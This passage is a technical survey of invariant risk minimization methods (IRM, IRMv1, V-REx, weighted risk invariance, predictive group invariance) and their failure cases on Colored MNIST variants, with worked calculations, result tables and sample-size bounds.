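With the Colored MNIST values, ERM gives $u=0.89$ and $v=-0.31$, while IRM gives $u=v=0.5$. When the loss is half the squared error, ERM's loss in the test environment is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero. IRMv1's gradient condition leads to the same predictor as IRM.

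This agreement depends on the amount of label noise. IRM's full constraint applies at each value of the representation, while IRMv1 checks only the overall scale of the predictions. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)\big]=0\quad\text{for every training environment } e .$$

This is a single average per environment, so overconfidence on one kind of image can cancel underconfidence on another. Kamath and colleagues observe that the left side is linear in $q_e$, so if it is zero at two different values of $q_e$, it is zero in every environment. Adding more environments therefore does not shrink the set of solutions.

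For the symmetric predictors described above, the condition has two kinds of solution. One is $u=v$, with the value 0 or $1-2\alpha$, and these are the two predictors that the full constraint also allows. The other satisfies

$$u+v=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha},\qquad uv=\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{(1-2\alpha)^2} .$$

These equations have real solutions only if $8\alpha(1-\alpha)\le1$, that is, if $\alpha$ is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. Kamath and colleagues first found the cutoffs numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then derived them exactly. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the unwanted solutions do not exist there. With 10% label noise, IRMv1's objective would have the wrong optimum.

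### When IRMv1 does worse than ERM

Kamath and colleagues work through such a case, with $\alpha=0.1$ and training environments at $q_e=0.2$ and 0.25. The digit is now the stronger signal in training. The table gives half the squared error, and the IRMv1 row shows the limit for a large penalty.

| Predictor | $u$ | $v$ | Loss at $q=0.2$ | Loss at $q=0.25$ | Loss at $q=0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
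| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does. It selects the predictor with the lowest training loss among the four with zero penalty. This is the wrong predictor as long as colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time on average, and adding more training environments below this rate does not change the choice. As the penalty weight rises from zero to infinity, the solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to the worse one, so the best weight is zero. Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure under the logistic loss with $\alpha=0.05$.

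The failure affects the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy. In the first three rows both $u$ and $v$ are positive, so all three predictors choose the label indicated by the digit and are right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test. The same is true of all the unwanted solutions when $\alpha$ is below the lower cutoff, because $u + v$ and $uv$ are both positive. In the idealised model, an accuracy table like the one for Colored MNIST would not reveal the failure, which would matter to anyone who uses the predicted probabilities.

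Equalising risks avoids this problem. A symmetric predictor has equal losses across environments only if $u=v$ or $u+v=2/(1-2\alpha)$, which is 2.5 here. The best predictor of the second kind has a higher loss, 0.28, so a strong V-REx penalty leads to the correct answer, $u=v=0.8$. As before, this relies on the digit being equally noisy in every environment.

The results are less clear-cut with real images and networks. Kamath and colleagues trained a small network 100 times on each version of the task, with random hyperparameters. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM but did not reach the best invariant predictor. The network with the lowest value of IRMv1's training objective had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero. In the version with 10% label noise, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally, so the predicted disadvantage did not fully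 appear. It was more visible in a network that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

Sampling noise can leave the exact gradient condition with no useful solution. With $\alpha=0.25$ and three environments with $q_e=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, the condition selects the digit. Kamath and colleagues find that after shifting the six probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling might, only the zero predictor satisfies it in all three environments. IRMv1 tolerates this change while its penalty weight is small, but above some weight its solution drops abruptly to zero. A researcher therefore needs a penalty strong enough to remove colour but weak enough that sampling noise doesn't force the solution to zero.

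### If colour were the stable feature

The two bits are interchangeable in these equations. Suppose colour matched the label 75% of the time everywhere, while the digit matched it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. IRM would keep the colour, discard the digit and score 75% in the test. ERM would follow the digit and score 10%. IRM's objective favours any feature whose relation to the label is constant across the environments the designer supplies, whether that feature is a shape or a colour, a cause or an effect.

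The same failure of IRMv1 can occur in a modified Colored MNIST. If colour predicted the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment, and the digit did so 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, a large penalty would put too much weight on the digit.

A real network would break this symmetry, since colour is visible in any inked pixel while digit shapes take longer to learn. The swapped benchmark would probably be easier for IRMv1, because the network would first learn the feature it should keep.

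### When a learned shortcut becomes a failure

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies ERM on the same two-bit model and asks what the training data alone reveal about failure in the test. Li measures each feature by its correlation with the label, which is twice its matching rate minus one. The digit's correlation is $\gamma$, and the colour's average correlation over the training environments is $\bar\rho$. With the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, Li proves that ERM answers by colour as soon as $\bar\rho>\gamma$. Its excess error over the digit rule in a test environment with colour correlation $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is then

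$$\frac{\gamma-\rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

For Colored MNIST, $\gamma$ is 0.5, $\bar\rho$ is 0.7 and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is $-0.8$. The excess error is 0.65, the difference between 75% and 10% accuracy. ERM's choice depends only on the average correlation, so it would make the same choice if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, with no variation between them to learn from.

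ERM's low score on Colored MNIST therefore depends both on what ERM learned and on how far the designers changed the relation between colour and label in the test environment. The same classifier would be 5 points more accurate than the digit rule if colour matched the label 80% of the time in the test. It falls behind the digit rule when the match drops below 75%, and does worse than guessing below 50%. In Li's example, which has one training distribution ($\gamma=0.55$, $\bar\rho=0.8$) and two test environments, the colour rule's error is 0.15 where the test correlation is 0.7 and 0.65 where it is $-0.3$. The digit rule's error is 0.225 in both.

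More training data makes ERM more likely to choose colour over the digit. If the learner picks either the colour rule or the digit rule by training error, the probability that it picks colour is at least $1-\exp(-n(\bar\rho-\gamma)^2/8)$ for $n$ examples. With Colored MNIST's values, this bound is above 99% for 1,000 examples.

Li's other theorem covers the case without label noise, where the shift is pure covariate shift. ERM still puts some weight on the colour, but always less than on the digit, so it makes no errors in any environment. Li's two features have the same size, whereas ERM failed in Example 2 of the linear unit tests because the invariant features were much smaller than the spurious ones. Removing the label noise from Colored MNIST would make the digit the best predictor in every environment, but a network might still not find it, because shapes in an image are harder to learn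 than colours. Li does not test IRM or REx.

### Choosing between two invariant features

Even the full IRM constraint can allow several invariant predictors, and a change in $P(X)$ can then lead to the wrong one being chosen. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given the first feature alone and $0.3X_2$ given the second alone. The average label given both features varies between environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

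The first feature takes its three values equally often everywhere. The second is 0 with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. When it is 0 it says nothing about the label, so it becomes less useful as $\theta_e$ rises. With half the squared error as the loss, the two predictors lose

$$R_e(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R_e(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta_e .$$

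If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, whose loss can rise to 0.50 elsewhere. The first feature's worst-case loss is slightly lower, by at most 0.03, but the mechanism is relevant to any benchmark that combines the two kinds of shift. Here the relation between each feature and the label stays fixed, and only the distribution of one feature changes. IRM's constraint does not detect this change, but a penalty on differences in risk does, and with a large enough weight it favours the first feature. Colored MNIST cannot test for this because its digits have the same distribution in every environment.

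## Colored MNIST with covariate shift added

In the original Colored MNIST, both training environments contain the same mix of digits and differ only in how often colour matches the label. Krueger and colleagues expected REx to do better than IRM when the mix of inputs also differed. To test this, they built three variants that each keep the original colour reversal and add a second difference between the training environments.

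### Varying classes, digits and shades

One parameter, $p$, controls the size of the added shift.

| Variant | Meaning of $p$ | Feature that shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Share of images that show a digit from 0 to 4 | Digit group, and with it the label |
| Digit | Share of images that show 1, 2, 6 or 7, with 0 and 5 removed from the data | Individual digits |
| Shade | Share of red images in the first of two reds, and of green images in the first of two greens | Shade of each colour |

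Krueger and colleagues vary $p$ from 0 to 0.5 and describe $p=0$ as the case of disjoint supports, in which no kind of image occurs in both training environments. They do not state which value each environment takes. The calculations below assume the simplest scheme that fits, in which one environment takes $p$ and the other $1-p$. Under this scheme, at $p=0$, one environment of the digit variant contains only the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the other only 3, 4, 8 and 9. At $p=0.5$ the added shift disappears.

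The class variant also changes $P(Y)$, because the label follows the digit group three times out of four. If a share $p$ of the images shows low digits, then

$$P(Y=1)=0.25\,p+0.75\,(1-p)=0.75-0.5\,p .$$

At $p=0.1$, label 1 makes up 70% of one environment and 30% of the other. The digit variant avoids this imbalance because each of its two sets has two low digits and two high ones. In the shade variant, the shade depends only on the colour, so changing how often each shade appears does not affect the labels.

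None of the variants changes the relation between digit group and label, so the digit rule errs on 25% of images in every environment at every $p$. The colour rule still errs on 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. If these two environments are equally large, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images, so Li's 2026 result gives the same grounds for expecting ERM to rely on colour at every $p$.

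In an appendix, Krueger and colleagues use a smaller example to explain why REx should handle a combination of shifts better. The input $X$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the label is binary. A second environment differs from the first only in $P(Y\mid X=2)$. A third differs from the first only in that $X=0$ is twice as common and $X=1$ is correspondingly less common. Equalising the first two risks requires the same loss at $X=2$ for both labels, so REx predicts even odds there. Equalising the first and third requires the average loss at $X=0$ to match that at $X=1$, so a model of limited capacity must fit both inputs equally well. They expect IRM to predict even odds at $X=2$ too, but to allocate capacity to inputs according to their frequency, as ERM does.

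### How disjoint inputs hide the concept shift

Limited capacity may not be the main obstacle for IRM in the Colored MNIST variants. In the shade variant at $p=0$, every image in the 80% environment has one pair of shades and every image in the 90% environment has the other, so a network can identify the environment from the shade and weight colour correctly in each. Because no image type occurs in both environments, a single function of the image gives the correct $P(Y\mid X)$ for all the training data.

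The training environments therefore differ only by covariate shift, even though colour still matches the label at two different rates. In that case, IRM's constraint does not rule out any ERM optimum. The optimal predictor on the training data uses colour to predict the label, so its accuracy is 10% when the relationship between colour and label reverses. The same argument applies to the digit variant, where the network would have to recognise individual digits to identify the environment.

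A partial overlap is not always enough to restore the constraint in its practical form, IRMv1. Code the labels as $\pm1$ and use squared error, so that colour has a correlation of 0.6 with the label in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. At $p=0.2$, take a predictor that ignores the digit and outputs $\pm a$ for one pair of shades and $\pm b$ for the other, with the sign given by the colour. IRMv1's penalty is zero in both environments if

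$$0.2\,(a^2-0.6a)+0.8\,(b^2-0.6b)=0,\qquad 0.8\,(a^2-0.8a)+0.2\,(b^2-0.8b)=0 .$$

These equations hold at $a\approx0.84$ and $b\approx0.50$. The summed squared error there is 1.04, compared with 1.50 for the best predictor that uses only the digit group. Both predictors have zero penalty, so the colour predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective at every $\lambda$. Such a solution exists for $p$ up to about 0.28. The digit variant leads to the same equations, with the two sets of digits replacing the two pairs of shades.

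V-REx does penalise this predictor, because its risks are 0.66 and 0.38. But a network that can identify the environment can equalise its risks while still relying on colour. At $p=0$, suppose a network answers by colour but gives the opposite answer for one in eight images from the 90% environment. Its error there rises from 0.10 to 0.20, matching its error in the other environment. These equal risks sum to 0.40, while the digit rule's sum to 0.50. An exact optimiser of the V-REx objective would therefore fail as well, and any success of V-REx at $p=0$ depends on training not finding such a solution.

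*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) linked IRM's success to the gap between environments in how often the spurious feature matches the label. In Krueger and colleagues' variants, that gap stays at ten percentage points, yet IRM's constraint becomes ineffective if the environments share no inputs. Zhu and colleagues (2025) attributed ERM's strength to the existence of a single optimal function across environments. At $p=0$, such a function also exists for both training environments, but it is not optimal for the test environment. A researcher could not distinguish this case from a harmless covariate shift using only the training data.

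### Three trials and a random search

V-REx had higher average test accuracy than IRM in all three variants. Each average is over three trials, which used hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM on the original dataset. MM-REx's results varied more than V-REx's.

Krueger and colleagues then drew 340 random hyperparameter settings for each value of $p$ to check whether poor settings explained IRM's failure. The search covered networks with 128 to 4,096 hidden units, penalty weights from 100 to 1,000,000 and training runs of 201 to 601 steps. It also varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the step at which the invariance penalty rises. For each method they counted how many settings gave a test accuracy above 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

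| Variant | $p$ | V-REx, settings above chance | Approximate number out of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.1 | 4.4% | 15 |
| Digit | 0.1 | 23.7% | 80 |
| Shade | 0.2 | 2.0% | 7 |

At small values of $p$, IRM never beat chance. V-REx's smallest count was seven successes, in the shade variant, and even that is unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, the probability that all seven successes went to V-REx would be 1 in 128.

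However, these rates are weak evidence that V-REx solves the task. A test accuracy of 51% counts as a success, although the digit rule would score 75%. Some of the successes may be little better than giving the same answer for every image, which would be right about half the time. In the shade variant, 98% of the settings failed even by this standard, and a researcher without test labels would have no obvious way to pick out the other 2%. The appendix shows that V-REx can also outperform IRM when each method's hyperparameters are tuned separately for every variant and every $p$, but that comparison requires knowing the test accuracy.

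The success rate was lowest in the shade variant, even though it was measured under a milder imbalance than the other two rates. The loophole in V-REx may partly explain this. The four shades have separate input channels, so a network can identify the environment almost at once, whereas in the digit variant it first has to learn shapes.

In the appendix, Krueger and colleagues tighten the definition of success by requiring training accuracy to exceed test accuracy. A network that does better on the test has usually learned a degenerate rule such as "the opposite of the colour". By this definition, V-REx often has a higher success rate than IRM below $p=0.5$. IRM has the higher rate above $p=0.5$, because V-REx produces more degenerate networks in that range. This reversal seems inconsistent with a scheme of $p$ and $1-p$, under which 0.1 and 0.9 would describe the same task in the class and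 shade variants. The results calculated above for $p=0.2$ are therefore only illustrative, but the argument for $p=0$ requires only disjoint supports.

### Unfamiliar and rearranged colours

Krueger and colleagues' variants mix concept shift with covariate shift, so it is difficult to tell which one makes a method fail. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, built a coloured-digit benchmark without label noise. The digit always determines the label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ never changes and only the input distribution shifts. They consider this a better testbed than the original Colored MNIST, whose designers had to alter true labels to make ERM fail.

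The task is to name the digit, from 1 to 9. Each digit has its own colour, which it wears in 80% of its training images. The remaining 20% are in one of ten other colours, which say nothing about the digit. Ahmed and colleagues then test the network on three sets:

- The in-distribution set follows the same colouring scheme as the training data.
- The set with unfamiliar colours uses ten colours that never occur in training. Ahmed and colleagues call this non-systematic shift.
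- The set with rearranged colours uses the nine digit colours, but no digit appears in its own. They call this systematic shift.

ERM scores 99.6% on the first set, 53.3% on the second and 38.7% on the third. The first score shows that ERM learned shapes. A fifth of the in-distribution images have uninformative colours, so even if all of its errors fell on those images, it would name 98% of them correctly. It fails when a digit has a colour that appeared only with other digits in training.

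Adding such combinations to the training set solves most of the problem. In a second version, Ahmed and colleagues gave the 20% minority the colours of other digits instead of ten new colours. ERM's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 97.6% on rearranged colours and from 53.3% to 85.1% on unfamiliar colours. The optimal predictor was the same in both versions and neither run used an invariance penalty, so ERM's failure in the first version came from missing support in the training data.

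IRM and REx need environments, but the dataset has none, so Ahmed and colleagues infer two groups using an earlier method by Creager and colleagues. They first train a network by ERM for one pass through the data. A second set of small networks then splits the examples of each class into two groups to maximise IRMv1's penalty on the ERM network. Because an early ERM network relies on colour, this split separates images in their usual colour from the rest with 97% accuracy. Like Li and Xie's 2025 method, this approach needs ERM to pick up the shortcut first.

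Ahmed and colleagues' own penalty is called *predictive group invariance* (PGI). For each class $c$, let $\bar p_c^{\,\text{maj}}$ be the network's average predicted distribution over labels for images in the majority group, and $\bar p_c^{\,\text{min}}$ the same average for the minority group. The objective is

$$\text{average loss}\;+\;\lambda\sum_c \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_c^{\,\text{min}}\,\big\|\,\bar p_c^{\,\text{maj}}\big),$$

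where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Suppose the network gives sevens in their usual colour a 99% probability of being sevens on average, and sevens in other colours only 60%. If all other digits count as one outcome, the divergence is about 1.2. It falls to zero when colour makes no difference to the average prediction. The penalty acts on the features and leaves the final layer fixed, so the network cannot satisfy it by adjusting that layer.

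The table gives mean accuracies in per cent over five trials.

| Method | In-distribution | Unfamiliar colours | Rearranged colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.60 | 53.26 | 38.72 |
| IRMv1 | 99.47 | 63.24 | 55.19 |
| REx | 98.95 | 72.12 | 71.18 |
| Group DRO | 89.47 | 70.53 | 79.17 |
| ERM with less weight on the majority group | 98.51 | 75.01 | 84.85 |
| Matching feature distributions within each class | 99.40 | 97.17 | 97.86 |
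| PGI | 99.05 | 98.58 | 98.48 |

IRMv1 and REx both improve on ERM, even though only the inputs shift and an invariance constraint should therefore exclude no optimum. Giving the majority group less weight does better than either, which suggests that much of their gain comes from giving minority images more weight. The two best methods compare the groups class by class. Ahmed and colleagues also tried class-by-class versions of IRMv1 and REx, which scored 61.1% and 80.0% on rearranged colours. As on the original Colored MNIST, matching distributions within classes is safe only because the digits are alike in both groups. If the minority group contained harder images, the penalty would push the network to treat the evidence from hard and easy images as equally strong.

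The ranking is less clear with photographs. Ahmed and colleagues placed cut-out objects of nine kinds on coloured backgrounds or photographed scenes, again with an 80% association between object and background. The next table gives accuracies on rearranged backgrounds, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets.

| Backgrounds | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 1.1 (90.6) | 2.1 (91.6) | 2.7 (91.7) | 51.6 (78.2) |
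| Scenes | 29.2 (81.1) | 28.8 (80.9) | 29.6 (81.6) | 36.3 (75.0) |

Random guessing would give 11% accuracy, so on plain colours the first three methods mostly predict from the background and get the wrong answer. PGI helps in both cases but lowers in-distribution accuracy by 12 points on colours and 6 on scenes. The inferred groups are only 80% accurate on scenes, and using the true groups raises PGI's accuracy on rearranged scenes to 42.7%.

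These results depend heavily on hyperparameter choice. In the validation data behind all of these scores, half the images have unfamiliar colours or backgrounds and half have rearranged ones. On the coloured digits, PGI's accuracy on rearranged colours is still 97.5% when the validation set contains only unfamiliar colours, but it drops to 58.2% when the set contains only in-distribution images.

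### When equal risks are the wrong target

In Krueger and colleagues' variants, every digit has the same label noise, so the digit rule has the same risk in every environment, however often each digit occurs. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) does not assume equal label noise. It calls a change in the distribution of the invariant features *invariant covariate shift*. If some values of those features have noisier labels than others, such a shift makes one environment harder than another even for the correct predictor, as with the hazy photographs of animals on sand. $P(Y\mid X_{\rm inv})$ stays fixed, unlike in the linear benchmarks on which REx failed, and only the share of difficult inputs changes.

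For a small example, let half of the digits be "easy", with 10% of their labels flipped, and the other half "hard", with 40% flipped. Environment A has 80% easy digits, and colour matches the label 80% of the time. Environment B has 20% easy digits, and colour matches the label 90% of the time. The digit rule errs on

$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.4=0.16\quad\text{in A},\qquad 0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.4=0.34\quad\text{in B},$$

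while the colour rule errs on 0.20 and 0.10. The variance of the risks is 0.0081 for the digit rule and 0.0025 for the colour rule. The colour rule also has the lower sum, so V-REx prefers it at every penalty weight.

Weighted Risk Invariance (WRI) compares the environments after reweighting their examples. Each example in environment $i$ gets a weight equal to the probability density of its invariant features in environment $j$, and vice versa:

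$$R^{i,j}(f)=\mathbb E_{P_i}\big[p_j(x_{\rm inv})\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The penalty is the squared difference $(R^{i,j}-R^{j,i})^2$, summed over pairs of environments. In the example, easy digits make up 0.8 of environment A and get weight 0.2, while in environment B they make up 0.2 and get weight 0.8. Easy and hard digits therefore each have a total weight of 0.16 in both environments.

| Rule | Risk in A | Risk in B | Weighted risk in A | Weighted risk in B |
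|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by digit group | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Answer by colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.032 |

Only the digit rule now has zero penalty. If the objective counts the pair of environments once, the digit rule has the lower objective value when the penalty weight exceeds about 195. Dividing the weighted risks by the total weight of 0.32 gives 0.25 and 0.25 for the digit rule and 0.20 and 0.10 for the colour rule. These are the risks in the original Colored MNIST, so the reweighting has removed the covariate shift but left the concept shift.

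The weights must depend on the invariant features alone. Classical importance weighting matches the distribution of the whole input, including colour, which can make a stable relation look unstable. In the original Colored MNIST, digit group and colour agree in 65% of images in the first training environment and 70% in the second. Reweighting the first environment to 70% agreement would raise the digit rule's accuracy there from 75% to 77.5%, but leave it at 75% in the second. A method that looks for a constant relation would then wrongly reject the digit as an invariant feature.

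WRI also needs the environments to overlap. If A contained only easy digits and B only hard ones, every weight would be zero, so no rule would be penalised. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the ERM part of the objective dominates where there is no overlap. WRI would therefore not help in the digit variant at $p=0$.

A predictor that ignores spurious features must have equal weighted risks across environments, but a predictor with equal weighted risks may still use those features. Wong and colleagues prove that equal weighted risks rule this out for a linear regression in which the spurious features are effects of the target, provided that there are more environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough to avoid degenerate equations. They show that the second condition holds with probability 1 if the weights are ratios of densities. They only conjecture it for plain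 densities, which they use in practice because ratios can become very large.

### Weighted Risk Invariance in practice

In practice, the invariant features and their densities are unknown, so Wong and colleagues alternate between training the predictor with the density weights held fixed and updating a model of the learned features' density in each environment. An extra term in the objective discourages very low densities, since the penalty could otherwise be removed easily by making all the density weights small. They do not prove that this procedure converges to an invariant predictor. In a two-feature Gaussian example with exact densities for the learned features, WRI reduced the predictor's weight on the spurious feature to zero even when training started with no weight on the invariant feature, while ERM kept a non-zero spurious weight.

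A second simulation shows that a correct predictor can have very different error rates in two environments. The label is 1 if $X_{\rm inv}$ plus a standard normal noise term is positive, so inputs near zero are hard to classify. The standard deviation of $X_{\rm inv}$ is 2 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The best invariant rule predicts the label from the sign of $X_{\rm inv}$, and it errs on 14.8% of examples in the first environment and 35.2% in the second. V-REx and IRM both learned decision boundaries that used the spurious feature, while WRI's boundary depended mostly on the invariant feature. Wong and colleagues chose the penalty weights for this comparison roughly by eye.

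Wong and colleagues' main synthetic test uses two versions of Colored MNIST. In HCMNIST, the rate of label noise depends on the digit. HCMNIST-CS also gives each environment its own mix of digits. They first reduce each image to its digit and colour, then calculate the penalties for a predictor that uses only one of the two. On HCMNIST, the V-REx penalty is zero for the digit and 0.0054 for colour. On HCMNIST-CS, it is 0.0011 for the digit and 0.0004 for colour, so V-REx penalises the correct predictor, which uses the digit, more than the one that uses colour. The WRI penalty for the digit is zero on both versions, but for colour it falls from 0.0047 to 0.0008. Some of that fall is expected, because the weights shrink as the environments overlap less.

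With the full images, the test accuracies in per cent are:

| Method | HCMNIST | HCMNIST-CS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

Adding the covariate shift lowers V-REx's score by 9 points and IRM's by 6, but WRI's by less than 1. V-REx still does better than ERM on HCMNIST-CS, even though its penalty favours relying on colour there. Model selection may partly explain both of these scores, because Wong and colleagues select every model on validation data from the test environment. They argue that validation data from the training environments would not represent the shifts they want to study. But selecting models this way can favour a partly trained network that does not yet rely on colour, which would explain why ERM scores about 50% here and only 17% on the original dataset.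 The table therefore compares the scores each method can reach with help from test labels, averaged over five random seeds.

Wong and colleagues attribute IRM's loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. IRMv1 averages its gradient over the whole environment, so a violation confined to a small region of inputs has little effect on the penalty and takes many examples to detect. They say IRM is certain to find an invariant predictor given unlimited data. The calculation for the shade and digit variants at $p=0.2$ casts doubt on this for IRMv1, since its objective favoured colour there even with exact expectations. When digit frequencies differ, a digit carries information about the environment, which gives IRMv1 more ways to reach zero penalty while using colour.

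WRI's advantage depends on the learned densities, which Wong and colleagues test separately. They mirror the test digits and check whether the density model assigns them lower values than normal digits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, WRI's densities score 0.595, while the prediction confidences of ERM, IRM and V-REx score between 0.525 and 0.565. The density model is only slightly better than chance at recognising shapes that never occurred in training, but it may still be accurate enough for reweighting, which requires only the relative frequencies of digits that occur in both environments.

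## Four causal sources of shift compared

Krueger and colleagues' variants change both the mix of inputs and the relation between colour and label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (ICLR 2021) separates these two kinds of shift. It keeps the digit task of Colored MNIST but varies why colour and label are correlated: selective sampling, a hidden variable that affects both, an effect of the label on the colour, or a mixture of the last two. Of these, only selective sampling gives pure covariate shift.

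### How each version colours the digits

The two training environments share the MNIST training digits equally, and the MNIST test digits form the test environment. Let $Y_g$ be the digit group, 0 for low digits and 1 for high ones. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 otherwise. Three of the versions come from one pair of equations for the label $Y$ and the colour code $C$:

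$$Y=Y_g\oplus N,\qquad C=G\,(Y\oplus N^e)+(1-G)\,(N\oplus N^e).$$

The noise rates are the same as in the original. The label noise $N$ is 1 with probability 0.25. The colour noise $N^e$ is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training, depending on the environment, and 0.9 in the test. The switch $G$ is 1 with probability $\theta$.

- At $\theta=1$ the colour is a noisy copy of the label. This anti-causal version is the original Colored MNIST.
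- At $\theta=0$ the colour is a noisy copy of $N$, the event that flips the label. $N$ is then a confounder.
- At $\theta=0.8$ the switch mixes the two mechanisms, which gives the hybrid version.

The covariate-shift version has no label noise and works by discarding images:

1. Take a digit and set its label to $Y=Y_g$.
2. Draw a colour code of 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the digit.
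3. Keep the pair with probability $1-\psi_e$ if colour and label match, and with probability $\psi_e$ if they do not. The values of $\psi_e$ are 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test.
4. Colour the digits that remain.

The next table gives each version's causal graph and the share of images whose colour matches their label, assuming the two digit groups are equally common.

| Version | Causal graph | Match in training | Match in test |
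|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | digit → label → kept ← colour | 90%, 80% | 10% |
| Confounded | digit → label ← $N$ → colour | 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Anti-causal | digit → label → colour, $N$ → label | 90%, 80% | 10% |
| Hybrid | both of the last two | 82%, 74% | 18% |

In the covariate-shift version, step 3 keeps each digit with probability one half, whatever its label and environment. The mix of digits therefore stays the same, and each digit occurs in both colours in every environment. Only the frequencies of the digit and colour combinations change.

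### Two pairs of versions that nearly coincide

Selection leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed only because the digit determines the label. Suppose a high digit had label 1 only with probability $p$. Among the high digits kept in the colour that usually goes with label 0,

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{p\,\psi_e}{p\,\psi_e+(1-p)(1-\psi_e)} .$$

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* describes this probability as relatively stable across environments when $p$ is high, but that is true only when $p$ is very high. At $p=0.99$, the probability rises from 0.92 in the first training environment to almost 1 in the test environment, while at $p=0.95$ it rises from 0.68 to 0.99.

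At $p=0.75$ the formula gives 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96, the same values as in the anti-causal version, so the two versions produce the same distribution of coloured images and labels. Without label noise, the anti-causal version also has the same distribution as the covariate-shift version. No method that uses only images, labels and environments could distinguish selection from an arrow between label and colour.

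The confounded version is a recoding of the anti-causal one. Its colour alone carries no information about the label, because it indicates only whether the label has been flipped. But $C\oplus Y_g=Y\oplus N^e$, so a model that recognises the digit can convert the confounded colour into the anti-causal one. The best training rule predicts the digit's class for one colour and the opposite class for the other. It errs on 10% and 20% of images in the two training environments and 90% of test images, just as the colour rule does in the anti-causal version. This shortcut is harder for a network to learn because it requires combining shape and colour.

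### How many examples ERM and IRM need

The paper's theoretical target is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features $\Phi^*(X)$, namely $m(\Phi^*(x))=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi^*(X)=\Phi^*(x)]$. The paper assumes that the mean and variance of the target given these features are the same in every environment, so this predictor's mean squared error always equals the common variance $\xi^2$. It also assumes that, in some possible environment, the remaining features do not improve the prediction. No predictor can have an error below $\xi^2$ there, so none has a lower worst-case risk over all environments.

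To obtain sample sizes, the analysis relaxes IRMv1's penalty into a constraint. Among the predictors in a finite set $\mathcal H$ whose average squared gradient is at most $\epsilon$, IRM chooses the one with the lowest risk. The analysis estimates the squared gradient from pairs of examples in the same environment, because the expected product of two independent draws equals the square of their mean. It assumes upper bounds of $L$ on the loss and $L'$ on the gradient for a single example.

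Under covariate shift, two more assumptions apply: every environment covers the whole range of inputs, and $\mathcal H$ contains the best predictor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each method comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk if the total number of examples exceeds

$$n_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

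The second term for IRM doesn't grow with $|\mathcal H|$, because only the best predictor needs to pass the estimated constraint. The estimate can be inaccurate for the other predictors.

With a million candidates, $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, ERM's bound is about 14,000 examples and IRM's is about 14,560. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 instead, the second term becomes the larger one and IRM's bound rises to about 23,600. The bounds are therefore similar when the set of candidates is large relative to the strictness of the constraint. Both bounds give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so their similarity is only indirect evidence that the methods perform similarly.

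For confounders and anti-causal features, the paper starts from a linear model, $Y=\gamma^\top Z_1+\varepsilon$, in which the learner sees a scrambled mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $Z_1$ and has the same variance everywhere, but $Z_2$ may depend on it in any way. IRM's weights come within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal weights once the number of examples exceeds

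$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

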